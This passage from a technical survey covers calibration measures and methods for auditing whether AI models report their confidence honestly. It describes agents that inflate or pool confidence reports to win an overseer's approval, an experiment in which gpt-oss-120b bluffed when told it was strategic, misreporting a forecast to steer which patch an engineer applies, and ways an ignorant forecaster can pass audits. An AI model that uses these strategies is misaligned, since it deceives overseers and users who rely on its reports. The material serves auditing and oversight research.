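The last term is due to chance, and its sum over both bins is the same however the forecaster divides its reports between them. The forecaster can change only the first term, which is zero for true reports. Unlike ATB, the usual binned error divides each squared gap by the size of the bin, so a forecaster can reduce the effect of chance by merging bins.

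The smallest example has two tasks, with true probabilities of 25% and 75%.

| Expected error | Truth: 25% and 75% | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.234 | 0.188 |
| ATB | 0.094 | 0.094 |

ATB removes the vague report's advantage, but the vague forecaster still ties with the truthful one. A forecaster that knows the exact probabilities in a batch can replace them with their average without increasing its error. Hartline and colleagues show that telling the truth does strictly better if the forecaster must fix its reporting rule before the tasks are drawn. A batch may then contain more 25% tasks than 75% tasks, in which case a constant report of 50% will be too high.

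The margin is small, though. For calibrated reports in that setting, the expected ATB is the expected Brier score divided by the number of tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have an 80% chance of success and half have a 20% chance. With 1,000 tasks, the expected ATB is 0.00016 for honest reports and 0.00025 for always saying 50%. In a single audit, chance moves the ATB for always saying 50% by more than the difference between these two values. An auditor who wants to catch a model that withholds what it knows would still do better with the methods of the previous section.

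The independence assumption is also a real restriction. If two linked conjectures are equally likely to be both true or both false, reporting 50% for each gives an expected ATB of 0.25. Reporting 40% for one and 60% for the other gives a lower value, 0.226, because the random boundary sometimes separates the two reports and keeps their errors from adding up. A model that is unsure whether it is good at a whole family of tasks is in a similar position, since the outcomes are correlated given its uncertainty.

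### Why perfect truthfulness fails when outcomes arrive one by one

Hartline and colleagues left open whether a perfectly truthful measure could exist for sequential forecasting, where the forecaster sees each outcome before making its next report. In August 2026, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proved that every complete and sound measure rewards some misreport once the record is long enough, even when the outcomes are independent.

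The reason is easiest to see when the order of the rounds does not affect the measure. Suppose $n$ fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, are followed by $n$ rounds whose outcome is certain to be 1. With probability $2^{-n}$, every flip comes up 0. A truthful forecaster has then predicted 50% $n$ times for events that never happened, so its record looks badly miscalibrated. If it keeps predicting 50% in the certain rounds, it ends with $n$ zeros and $n$ ones at 50%, which looks perfectly calibrated. A complete and sound measure must give this record a lower error than the one it would get by staying truthful. A forecaster that lies only after this history therefore has a lower expected error than one that never lies.

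A measure could take the order of the rounds into account, so the full proof changes a record one round at a time. The first record comes from a forecaster who always says 50% about fair coin flips. In the last record, the reports are 100% whenever the event happens and 50% whenever it doesn't. The last record is miscalibrated, because the events given 50% never happen. If the record is long enough, its expected error must be higher than the first record's, so at least one of the single-round changes must raise the expected error. That change affects the record only if the event happens, when it replaces a report of 50% with one of 100%. So there is some history after which saying 50% about a certain event gives a lower expected error than truthfully saying 100%. The proof then constructs a process in which this history can occur and the next event is certain.

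The argument also gives a minimum for the forecaster's gain. If $\Delta_T$ is the difference in expected error between the final record and the first, some strategy gains at least

$$\frac{2^{\,2-T}}{T}\,\Delta_T .$$

The power of two appears because the forecaster may have to wait for an extremely unlikely run of outcomes. For 300 rounds, the factor multiplying $\Delta_T$ is about $10^{-92}$. With biased coins, the bound shrinks more slowly, but still exponentially.

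Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved related results in two manuscripts from 2026. According to *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, the manuscripts require the truth to be the best report even when outcomes depend on one another, and they use definitions of completeness and soundness closer to those of Haghtalab and colleagues. The paper finds that, under this stronger requirement, if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, any perfectly truthful measure must give the honest forecaster at least a third of the expected error of someone who always says 50%. The honest forecaster's error therefore cannot approach zero while the other forecaster's stays high, however long the record.

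### An allowance for chance and a small squared-error term

The proof leaves room for measures under which lying gains almost nothing, and the same paper constructs some. Start with a suitable complete and sound measure, such as smooth calibration error. Subtract an allowance $\tau$ for chance, count anything below zero as zero, and add the Brier score with a small weight $\lambda$:

$$\max(\text{error}-\tau,\,0)+\lambda\cdot\frac1T\sum_t(f_t-y_t)^2 .$$

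A truthful forecaster's error usually falls within the allowance, so the forecaster has no reason to repair an ordinary record by misreporting. The squared-error term then penalizes false reports. Both $\tau$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero as the record grows, which keeps the measure complete and sound.

In the 300-round example, let both be 0.05. After 54 heads, the truthful forecaster's error of 0.013 is well within the allowance, so eight false reports would gain nothing, and they would add about 0.0003 through the Brier score. Repair helps the forecaster only if the number of heads is more than 15 away from 50, which happens about once in 550 records. The expected gain from repair falls from 0.013 under the ordinary calibration error to about 0.00001.

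The paper gives explicit bounds on the gain from misreporting for one version, based on kernel calibration error, which compares forecasts in pairs and can give more weight to pairs that are close together. With an allowance of 0.1, no strategy can gain more than $4\times10^{-10}$ with 10,000 forecasts, or about 0.0006 with 1,000. But this allowance also hides real faults. If a model overstated every probability by 8 points, the calibration part would normally show no error, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the squared-error part would rise by only 0.0006.

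### Using these measures in an audit

An auditor who can collect all the reports before revealing any outcomes should do so and use ATB, as long as the tasks are reasonably independent. If the model must receive outcomes between reports, the measure with an allowance is better. In both cases, the incentive to misreport for a better score can be made negligible.

A pass mark can bring back the incentive to misreport. All these guarantees concern the expected score, but a model that only needs to pass does best by maximizing its chance of scoring below the mark. In the example with two tasks, suppose the auditor passes any ATB below 0.1. The truthful forecaster passes 56% of the time, and one who always says 50% passes 62.5% of the time. With a mark of 0.21, the truthful forecaster always passes, and the other's pass rate stays at 62.5%. Rewarding models in proportion to their scores, instead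 of passing or failing them, avoids this problem.

The guarantees also assume that the forecaster cares only about its score. In the 300-round example, reporting 50% for one outcome that is certain to be zero incurs a penalty of about 0.00004 under the measure with an allowance, so even a slight interest in what the user does next could outweigh it.

A truthful measure also does not expose a forecaster who knows nothing. Truthfulness compares the different reports an informed forecaster could make, not an informed forecaster with an ignorant one. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a forecaster with no knowledge of the process can keep its total error under their measure to the order of $\sqrt T$ on every sequence, even without randomising. A truthful forecaster of fair coin flips has an error of the same order. The allowance makes bluffing even easier. Over 10,000 rounds, defensive forecasting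 keeps the smooth calibration error below 1.4 points, so an allowance of 10 points reduces the calibration part of the score to zero. Only the squared-error part can then distinguish the ignorant forecaster from the expert, and like any Brier score, it has no fixed pass mark.

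## When the model gains from being believed

Under a truthful measure, a forecaster can't improve its score by misreporting, but it may still gain from misreporting in other ways. A coding agent that earns a fee for every task benefits when the engineer believes it will succeed. Training can accidentally create a similar incentive if the people who rate a model's answers prefer confident ones.

### How far a stake moves the report

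Suppose the model believes the probability is $p$ and states $q$. It pays a squared-error penalty with weight $w$ and receives a benefit $b$ per unit of stated probability. Leaving out a term that does not depend on $q$, its expected payoff is

$$V(q) = -w(q-p)^2 + bq .$$

The derivative, $-2w(q-p)+b$, is zero at

$$q^* = p + \frac{b}{2w}.$$

With $w=1$ and $b=0.2$, a model whose belief is 60% reports 70%. It loses 0.01 on the score and gains 0.02 from the stake. Even a tiny benefit moves the report a little, because for small misreports the penalty grows with the square of the misreport while the benefit grows in proportion to it. Doubling the weight on the score halves the shift.

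*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to other proper scores. With the logarithmic score and a small stake, the shift is about $b\,p(1-p)/w$. The same values of $b$ and $w$ shift the report by 5 points when the model's belief is 50%, but by only 1 point when it is 95%.

A calibration test easily detects the constant shift because events given 70% happen 60% of the time, and the other reports are also too high. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 170 answers at a stated 70% would give an 80% chance of detection. A user who knows the shift can subtract 10 points to recover the model's belief, except at the top of the scale, where the model reports 100% for everything it believes is at least 90% likely.

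In practice, the gain often depends on a decision. Suppose an engineer delegates a task when the model states at least 80%, and the model gains 0.04 each time she does. With $w=1$, the model gains from raising a report to 80% whenever the squared distance between the report and the belief is below 0.04, so whenever the belief is above 60%. If the model's beliefs are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, three ways of reporting compare as follows.

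| Reporting rule | Tasks delegated | Penalty for misreporting | Net payoff per task | Success rate at a stated 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Half | 0 | 0.020 | 80% |
| Raise lower beliefs to 80% | All | 0.007 | 0.033 | 70% |
| State 80% for every task | All | 0.013 | 0.027 | 80% |

The model gains most by overstating only its lower beliefs, but a calibration test would expose this. If it states 80% every time, it passes the test and still gains a third more than it would by reporting honestly. An auditor who bars miscalibrated models therefore gives the model a reason to stop exaggerating and instead withhold information while staying calibrated.

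### The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma

Lovén and colleagues study this kind of approval rule in general. An AI agent chooses an action and states its confidence, and an overseer approves the action if the confidence is high enough. The agent is fully helpful if it always chooses the most valuable action, and fully autonomous if the overseer approves everything it does. It is calibrated, in a stricter sense than elsewhere, if its stated confidence equals the true chance of success on every task. The trilemma is that no agent can be all three if, on some tasks, even the most valuable action has too low a chance of success to meet the overseer's threshold.

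On such a task, an agent that chooses the best action and reports honestly will report confidence below the threshold, so the overseer withholds approval. The agent can keep any two of the three properties by accepting the refusal, inflating its confidence, or choosing a safer, less valuable action that it can honestly expect to complete.

Put this way, the result is less alarming than its name suggests. It applies equally to an honest agent with no stake in approval, and such an agent loses only the autonomy that the overseer meant to withhold. The result also depends on the strict meaning of calibration. Under the ordinary meaning, an agent can report its average success rate on every task and, if that average clears the threshold, have all three properties. Lovén and colleagues point this out, and warn that an agent that passes a standard calibration audit may be pooling its reports in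 this way.

The paper's claims about inflated reports also assume that the agent knows its exact chance of success, has no reputation to protect when it makes each decision, and finds the report that earns the most reward. Training may not find that report. If approval depends on a sharp threshold, a slightly higher report lowers the agent's score without winning approval, so an agent that learns by small steps could stay honest. If the chance of approval rises smoothly with stated confidence, small steps lead the agent to inflate its reports.

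An overseer who knows how much the agent gains from approval can still make the right decisions. Suppose she wants to approve tasks with at least a 70% chance of success, and the agent gains 0.04 from approval with $w=1$. She sets the threshold at 90%. The agent then states 90% when the true chance is between 70% and 90%. When the chance is below 70%, it reports honestly, because it would lose more by exaggerating than it would gain from approval. She approves exactly the tasks she wanted, although tasks rated 90% succeed less often than that and the agent would fail a calibration test. The method requires the gain to be known and the same on every task. It also fails once the gain exceeds 0.09, because the agent would then be willing to state even 100% on some tasks with less than a 70% chance.

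### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) replaces the scoring penalty with a reputation. In each of two rounds, a user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort equivalent to 0.50, or pay an AI agent 0.10 to attempt it. The agent learns whether its chance of success is 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one), and reports one of those two numbers. Given these values, she should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

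The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic. A strategic agent wants only to collect fees. She also doesn't know whether the agent is able or less able. For an able agent, 80% of tasks are easy, and for a less able one, 20% are. She finds out whether the agent can do a task only if she delegates it.

In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game, because a strategic agent can gain by misreporting. Suppose the user expected every agent to report honestly. If an agent reported 85% and failed, the user would blame bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail too, and think no worse of the agent. A strategic agent could then report 85% on a hard task, collect the fee and lose nothing.

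How much a strategic agent over-reports depends on its reputation. If the user trusts the agent enough to excuse a failure, it reports 85% on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, the agent reports 85% on every hard task only when it puts enough weight on the current fee. Otherwise, it reports 85% on only some of them. These results assume that the user delegates only after a high report.

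An agent may also have a reason to call an easy task hard, because a user who does the task herself never sees the agent fail. This helps the agent only if she treats a report that a task is hard at least as favourably as a report that it is easy. In equilibrium, she does so only if she thinks the agent is probably not honest, and an agent that hides easy tasks also makes some hard ones sound easier than they are.

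The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, play the agent. The prompt described the game, told the model that it was "STRATEGIC" and highly capable, and instructed it to maximise its total payoff. It also stated the true chance of success, so the model could not misreport through ignorance. Across about 4,000 prompts that varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the first round, the model claimed 85% confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

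The model bluffed less often than the theory predicts, doing so 72% of the time in situations where a strategic agent should always bluff. It also underestimated how likely the user was to delegate, giving an average probability of 68% in cases where she was certain to do so.

A calibration test with enough data would expose this behaviour. If an able agent bluffed at the measured rates, its reports of 85% would come true about 76% of the time. Roughly 150 such reports would probably be enough to detect the gap, but the user in the game sees at most two outcomes.

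Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so even a user who knew how often the agent bluffed could not recover it. The calculation uses an idealised user instead of real people, and assumes that a strategic agent always claims high confidence in the second round.

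In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. Each question appeared once in a plain prompt and once inside the game.

| | Plain prompt | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong (points) | 28.5 | 13.9 |

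Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from a drop in accuracy that the researchers could not explain. The last row is better evidence of distorted reporting, because the model's confidence became much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What an assigned payoff can show

The experiment shows that a current model can misreport a probability available to it, in the direction that benefits it, when someone gives it a reason to. It doesn't show that deployed models have such a reason or act on it, because the prompt assigned the motive and stated that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. To study deployed models, researchers would have to leave out the assigned role and vary only the consequences of the report.

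The 56% is also specific to one model and one prompt. Other wordings of the same game produced rates up to 86%. Arghal and colleagues note that a provider could use this sensitivity to increase misreporting through instructions users never see.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models without offering them a reward. Some prompts requested false answers, while others put the models under pressures that might lead them to deceive. After each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be correct and, separately, how firmly it could defend it. When the researchers asked Qwen3-32B for plain falsehoods on one set of questions, its correctness rating fell by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest scores for detecting deceptive answers by their low correctness ratings were 99% when the prompt had requested falsehoods and 89% when it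 had not, where guessing would score 50%.

The models gained nothing from having these ratings believed, whereas in the Confidence Game the fee depended on the stated number. Asking a model separately whether its answer is correct may therefore be informative while no decision depends on the rating, but an overseer who starts using the rating to approve answers gives the model a stake in it. The method can also fail when the model has no stake. Some models that other researchers had trained to give false answers after a hidden trigger rated those answers as likely to be correct.

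### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also influence the event it describes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a bank run. Readers withdraw their money if the number alarms them, so a forecast of 10% leads to a 10% chance of a run, 60% leads to 60%, and 90% leads to 90%. Each is a fixed point, a forecast that is accurate once published.

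All three forecasts are honest, and each would pass a calibration test over many such banks. But the AI's choice between them affects how many banks fail. The Brier score rewards choosing a forecast that makes the outcome more predictable. Its expected penalty is 0.24 for the 60% forecast and 0.09 for each of the other two.

A proper score can even make an inaccurate forecast optimal. Suppose each extra point of stated probability raises the true chance of a bank run by half a point, and 60% is the only accurate forecast. An AI that states 60% expects a Brier penalty of 0.24. If it states 100%, the true chance rises to 80% and the expected penalty falls to 0.20. The AI therefore scores better by overstating the probability of a run, which also causes more runs.

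Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every proper score that makes the truth the only best report in ordinary forecasting, there are cases where the forecast influences the outcome and the only accurate forecast is not the best one to make. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence outcomes, an accurate forecast is almost never optimal, except possibly at probabilities of 0 or 1. If the event has only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a suitable score can bring the best report as close to an accurate one as the designer likes. With three or more outcomes, no score can guarantee this. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) offers a simple class of scores that discourage manipulation in a model that includes audits.

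The auditor can instead ask for conditional forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic in which a forecast of many infections leads the government to impose distancing, which prevents them. If the forecast is low, the government does nothing and infections rise. No single forecast can be right, but the model can correctly forecast many infections without distancing and few with it. This works when the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision.

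The model may still try to influence the decision. Suppose the engineer must apply one of two patches and picks the one with the higher forecast. Patch A works with probability 60% and patch B with probability 5%. If the model reports honestly, she applies A and the expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If it states 0% for A and 5% for B, she applies B and the expected penalty is about 0.05. Its scored forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and nobody finds out that it lied about A.

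Boeken and colleagues prove a general impossibility result for ordinary proper scores in this setting and propose two remedies. One ties the forecaster's score to the user's own payoff. The other estimates the gap between the forecast $f$ and the true probability $p$, so that predictable events no longer score better. For example, if two independent outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$ follow the same forecast, the product $(f-y_1)(f-y_2)$ has an expected value of $(f-p)^2$, which is zero for any accurate forecast. An auditor could get two such outcomes by running a patch twice, but could hardly do so for a bank run.

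### Training on proper scores

Developers could try to prevent a stake from shaping the model. Language models begin training on a proper score because the usual loss for predicting text is the logarithmic score, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. At that stage the text is fixed, and a model does best by giving its real probability for each next word. Later training often rewards answers that people prefer, which can reintroduce the stake.

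Adding a Brier penalty to that later reward limits the exaggeration but does not remove it. Lovén and colleagues show that the exaggeration is again half the ratio of the two weights, multiplied by the rate at which approval rises with stated confidence. To eliminate it, a developer has to remove the reward for confidence. If approval has a sharp threshold, adjusting the weights can make the best report jump from the truth to the threshold.

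One experiment tested the effect of such a payoff by selecting among a model's answers, without training the model. Qwen-2.5-7B produced up to 32 answers to each of 100 tasks, with confidence computed from its token probabilities. A program with access to the correct answers then chose the answer with the best combination of Brier score (lower is better) and a bonus for exceeding a confidence threshold. Without the bonus, choosing from 32 answers halved the Brier score compared with taking a single answer. When the bonus was weighted four times as heavily as the Brier score, the selected answers' Brier score was 41% worse than without the bonus. The experiment shows which reports the payoff favours, but not whether a model trained on it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

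Lovén and colleagues also suggest using two models, one that chooses the action and a critic, trained only on the Brier score, that states the confidence. The critic isn't rewarded for approval, but it needs the same information as the model that acts, and its errors near the threshold let some unsuitable tasks through.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that no part of training should give a model a stake in being believed. Its Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed dataset. Training may depend only on that dataset and a set of initial probabilities. Developers may not reward the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers, or choose between versions of it on that basis. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing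 an answer, but training never favours an answer because of those effects.

The data also need preparation. If someone writes on a web page that a bank is sound, the dataset records that they wrote it but leaves the bank's soundness to be estimated. This is meant to stop the Predictor from learning to imitate what people say, including what they say to persuade.

The safety argument concerns harms that would require many coordinated errors, such as consistently underestimating a danger across related questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that few possible predictors make such errors, even among those that fit the data equally badly, and that training has no reason to seek them out. If $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, and $C$ is the most by which training multiplies that share, then

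$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R .$$

If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number, so the inequality is only as reassuring as the arguments that both are small. The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data to produce a harmful predictor, and it does not cover harm from ordinary mistakes or deliberate misuse.

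One objection Bengio and colleagues discuss is that a predictor might develop a goal of its own during training, even though nothing rewards it. They reply that the predictor would still need a rare pattern of coordinated errors to act on that goal. Another objection is that published forecasts change outcomes. In their design, separate code rather than the Predictor chooses between possible fixed points, using explicit criteria that people can inspect. For the bank, someone would have to write a rule for choosing between 10% and 90%.

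The hardest objection is that a model's answers may not reflect what it knows internally. The Predictor would have to explain its estimates through statements whose probabilities are consistent with one another, which makes a false explanation harder to maintain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because some internal knowledge may be impossible to put into words.

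The proposal also offers little help with current models. It specifies what the data preparation must achieve but doesn't give a complete procedure, and the Predictor would not start from an existing language model. An auditor could use one part now by asking the developer whether user approval, revenue or other results of the model's answers influenced its training or the choice of which version to release. If they did, the auditor knows of a possible stake before examining any forecasts.

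## Asking for forecasts in advance and testing a frozen copy

An auditor who cannot rule out that a model has a stake in its answers needs a test that is hard to pass without knowledge. The theorem showing that an ignorant forecaster can pass covers only tests that use the forecasts made so far, so the auditor can collect every forecast before the first outcome arrives and look for a better test.

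### Forecasts for histories that never happen

A full theory gives a forecast for every possible history. For three days of weather, that means seven forecasts: one for the first day, two for the second (after a wet or a dry start) and four for the third. For thirty days, it means over a billion. A formula or a computer program can supply any of them on request, so nobody has to write them all out.

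Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem covers tests that they call future-independent. A future-dependent test may also use forecasts about histories that have not happened. Suppose a theory implies that if it rains tomorrow, it will rain again the day after. Today there is no data on either day, and a forecaster who works one day at a time never has to state this forecast. An auditor with a future-dependent test can reject the theory today partly because of this forecast.

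Getting the theory in advance is not enough unless the auditor also uses the additional forecasts it contains. The rule that passes the simplest test by cancelling its past errors fixes a forecast for every history, so it is itself a full theory. A forecaster could hand it over on the first day and still pass if the auditor only compared averages afterwards.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing

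Dekel and Feinberg (2006), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, showed that asking for forecasts in advance can make a difference. Their test assigns each theory a set of infinite outcome sequences and passes the theory if the real sequence is in the set. The set must have probability one under that theory, but it has probability zero under most others. For the theory that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, the set could be all sequences in which the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 30%.

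A forecaster who hands over a single wrong theory will usually fail this test, in a topological sense of "usually", but one who draws a theory at random may still pass. Dekel and Feinberg therefore modified the test so that every way of drawing theories is certain to fail on uncountably many sequences. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute this hypothesis. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) point out in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that, as a result, nobody can work out whether the modified test rejects a forecaster who always says 50% when the outcomes follow a simple three-day cycle.

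Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that does not need the hypothesis and has explicit formulas. It starts from a list of sequences that includes a continuation of every finite history. The sequences that end in endless zeros will do: 000…, 1000…, 01000…, 11000… and so on. For each listed sequence, the auditor uses the forecaster's theory to find a checkpoint. On the $i$-th sequence, this is the earliest day $t$ for which the theory implies

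$$P(\text{the data follow the sequence up to day } t \text{ and leave it later}) \le \frac{1}{2^{k+i}} .$$

In a simplified version, the auditor fixes $k$ and rejects the theory if the data match any listed sequence up to its checkpoint and then diverge from it. If the theory is true, the probabilities of these events add up to at most $1/2^k$, so with $k=5$ the auditor rejects a true theory at most one time in 32. In the full test, the auditor rejects the theory only if this happens for every $k$. A true theory then passes with probability one, but the auditor needs an infinite record to reach a verdict.

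Let 1 stand for rain and 0 for a dry day, and keep $k=5$. For a theory that gives a 50% chance of rain every day, the checkpoint on the all-dry sequence is day 6, because six dry days have a probability of 1/64 under that theory. For a theory that gives a 1% chance every day, the checkpoint is day 414.

Forecasts for histories that did not happen can affect the verdict. A third theory gives a 50% chance of rain every day, except that if the first six days are dry, it forecasts that it will never rain again. Its checkpoint on the all-dry sequence is day 5. If the first rain falls on day 6, the auditor rejects this theory but not the plain 50% theory, even though both have forecast 50% every day so far. The two differ only in their forecasts after six dry days, which did not happen.

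Suppose an ignorant forecaster picks at random between the 50% theory and the 1% theory. If 414 dry days are followed by rain, the auditor rejects whichever theory the forecaster picked. The same approach works against any way of drawing theories at random. Every theory has a checkpoint on the all-dry sequence, so there is some day by which the drawn theory has at least a 99.9% chance of having reached its checkpoint. If it stays dry until then and rains afterwards, the forecaster fails with at least that probability. For every finite history, the list includes a sequence that continues it, so the forecaster can be made to fail in a similar way however the data begin.

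As a result, an ignorant forecaster who judges a contract by its worst case will now refuse the one that pays an expert 100 dollars and imposes a fine of 2,000 dollars for failing the test. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that a forecaster who thinks the worst case unlikely may still accept. They do not claim that an ignorant expert will probably fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth.

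The test can miss obvious errors. With the list above, a forecaster who says 50% every day passes even if the weather repeats a cycle of two rainy days and one dry day, because the record never contains a long dry spell. A calibration test would easily catch this error, and the auditor can use both tests together. In the full version, adding the new test does not make a true theory any more likely to fail, and the combination still cannot be manipulated. Dekel and Feinberg called their own result "perhaps too strong" because it evaluates a theory of probabilities from a single observation, one infinite sequence.

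### How long an ignorant forecaster can last

Real audits end, and this removes most of the protection. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, consider any test that rejects a true theory with probability at most $\varepsilon$, including tests that use forecasts about histories that did not happen. Choose any number of days $m$, however large, and any small $\delta$. An ignorant forecaster can draw a full theory at random in such a way that it survives the first $m$ days with probability at least

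$$1-\varepsilon-\delta,$$

whatever the outcomes are. Only finitely many different records are possible in $m$ days, and this is enough for the minimax argument to work again.

No single way of drawing theories works for every audit length $m$, so the forecaster has to plan for a particular one. An auditor who announces a 1,000-day audit tells it which length to plan for. For any way of drawing theories, there is a dry spell that would expose the forecaster, but it can draw them so that no 1,000-day record is likely to do so. Foster and Vohra note that the time until an ignorant forecaster fails can be extremely long and depends on the forecaster.

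Even unlimited data help less than the possibility results suggest. Suppose the auditor believes that the weather follows one of ten known probability laws. A forecaster who knows the ten laws, but not which is true, can make the set of sequences on which it is likely to fail as improbable as it likes under all ten. That set can still be topologically large, but the auditor may have no reason to expect any sequence in it.

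A finite test can do more if the auditor rules out some laws in advance. Olszewski and Sandroni give the extreme case of only two possible theories. Suppose each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 80% under one theory and 20% under the other. After 100 days, there will be about 80 repeats or about 20, so the auditor can reject the wrong theory almost every time. An ignorant forecaster has to guess which theory is right, so it cannot guarantee much more than a 50% chance of passing.

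They also show that the permitted set can be very large. The auditor might exclude only theories whose forecasts stay too close to 50% on average, and pass any other theory that makes the observed record at least 20 times as probable as a fair coin would. An expert who correctly forecasts 80% or 20% every day will pass more than 99% of the time after 100 days. But if the data came from a fair coin, no theory would have more than a 5% chance of passing. So however an ignorant forecaster draws its theory, it must fail at least 95% of the time on some sequence. A process that is certain to produce that sequence is permitted, since its probabilities are all 0 or 1. The forecaster can therefore no longer be sure of passing after 100 days, although it may still pass if the actual weather follows an easier sequence.

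### A program as a full theory

Dekel and Feinberg observe that their method cannot test someone who predicts tomorrow's weather by intuition alone, because that person has no theory to hand over. A language model has something close to a theory, because once its weights, instructions and random seed are fixed, it gives a definite forecast after any history that fits in its input. An auditor with a copy of the model can ask for forecasts after histories that never happened, though there are far too many to try them all.

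*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies how much this kind of access helps. Its example is a medical board auditing a program that predicts patients' chances of surviving for five years. The board compares real outcomes with ones simulated from the program's probabilities, and the program passes if the board cannot tell them apart. The board might see only the patients and outcomes, or the predictions as well. It might also question the program about patients outside the sample, or read the code.

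If the board sees only recorded predictions, a program of moderate size, on the order of $s/\varepsilon^2$, can pass tests of size $s$ with a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the board can also query the program or read its code, the required size can grow faster than any polynomial in $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$, under plausible assumptions about which computations are hard. It is still possible to build a program that passes any given class of tests, but it may have to be enormous. Dwork and colleagues offer this result as a scientific argument for letting auditors query a prediction program instead of only giving them its past predictions.

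Auditors can check conditional forecasts for consistency before any outcome exists. If a model gives a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and an 80% chance of rain the day after if it does rain tomorrow, it should give a 40% chance of rain on both days. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that failures on some of these checks had a correlation above 0.9 with poor Brier scores. A forecaster who knows nothing can still pass by answering 50%, 50% and 25%. The researchers could not test one earlier group of forecasting systems because the interfaces those systems relied on had been retired, so auditors have a practical reason to keep a working copy.

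### Which strategies survive in a frozen copy

An auditor with a copy of the model can freeze its weights, reset its memory before each question, show it invented histories and withhold every outcome until it has given its last report. The papers above do not analyse this combination, so the conclusions below are inferences from their results and from how each strategy works.

| Strategy | Frozen copy that sees outcomes | Frozen copy that sees none | A further check |
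|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling past errors | Works | Blocked | Change the question but keep the record |
| Repairing the record with false reports | Works | Blocked | Ask the same question after different records |
| Stating a known base rate | Works | Works | Change the mix of tasks |
| Blending forecasts | Works | Works | Repeat and reword the question |

A model with frozen weights can still choose forecasts that offset its past errors if its prompt includes past outcomes. To check for this, the auditor can show the model the same record twice, followed once by a trivial task and once by a nearly impossible one. A model that only offsets errors will give the same forecast both times. The auditor could also compute each forecast in advance and invent an outcome that contradicts it, but Oakes's theorem implies that an honest model with a fixed rule would fail that test too.

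Withholding the outcomes is more effective. The calibration error equals the average report if none of the events happen, and one minus the average report if all of them do. These two numbers add up to one, so at least one of them is 50 percentage points or more. Without feedback, therefore, no forecaster can guarantee an error below 50 points, whereas Hart's forecaster, who sees each outcome, can guarantee an error of at most 10 points after 1,000 days. A forecaster who sees no outcomes also can't repair its record, because it doesn't know whether 46 or 54 of the coin flips landed heads.

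Withholding outcomes can also make an honest forecaster fail. Dawid contrasts a forecaster who learns from each day's weather with one who forecasts every day of the coming year in advance. Kadane and Lichtenstein found that, when the order of events carries no information, a coherent forecaster without feedback expects to be calibrated only if it regards the events as independent. Suppose a model thinks it equally likely that it can solve 90% or 50% of a new family of tasks. Its honest report for each task is 70%, which will be about 20 points off in either case. With feedback, it would soon learn which rate was right. The no-feedback audit therefore avoids the impossibility theorem by dropping the requirement that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities should pass whatever they are. The auditor can reduce this error by pooling many unrelated families. With 40 families like this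 one, the typical gap between the forecast and the overall success rate falls to about 3 points.

A model with an accurate estimate of the base rate can pass without feedback by reporting that rate for every task. If 70% of tasks succeed and their outcomes are independent, reporting 70% for each of 1,000 tasks gives an expected calibration error of about 1.2 points. The auditor can make this harder by changing the mix of tasks without announcing it. If one batch has a success rate of 90% and another 50%, a constant report of 70% is off by 20 points in both. The auditor must choose the batches by features visible before the outcomes, such as patch length, because selecting tasks that failed would make even an honest model look overconfident.

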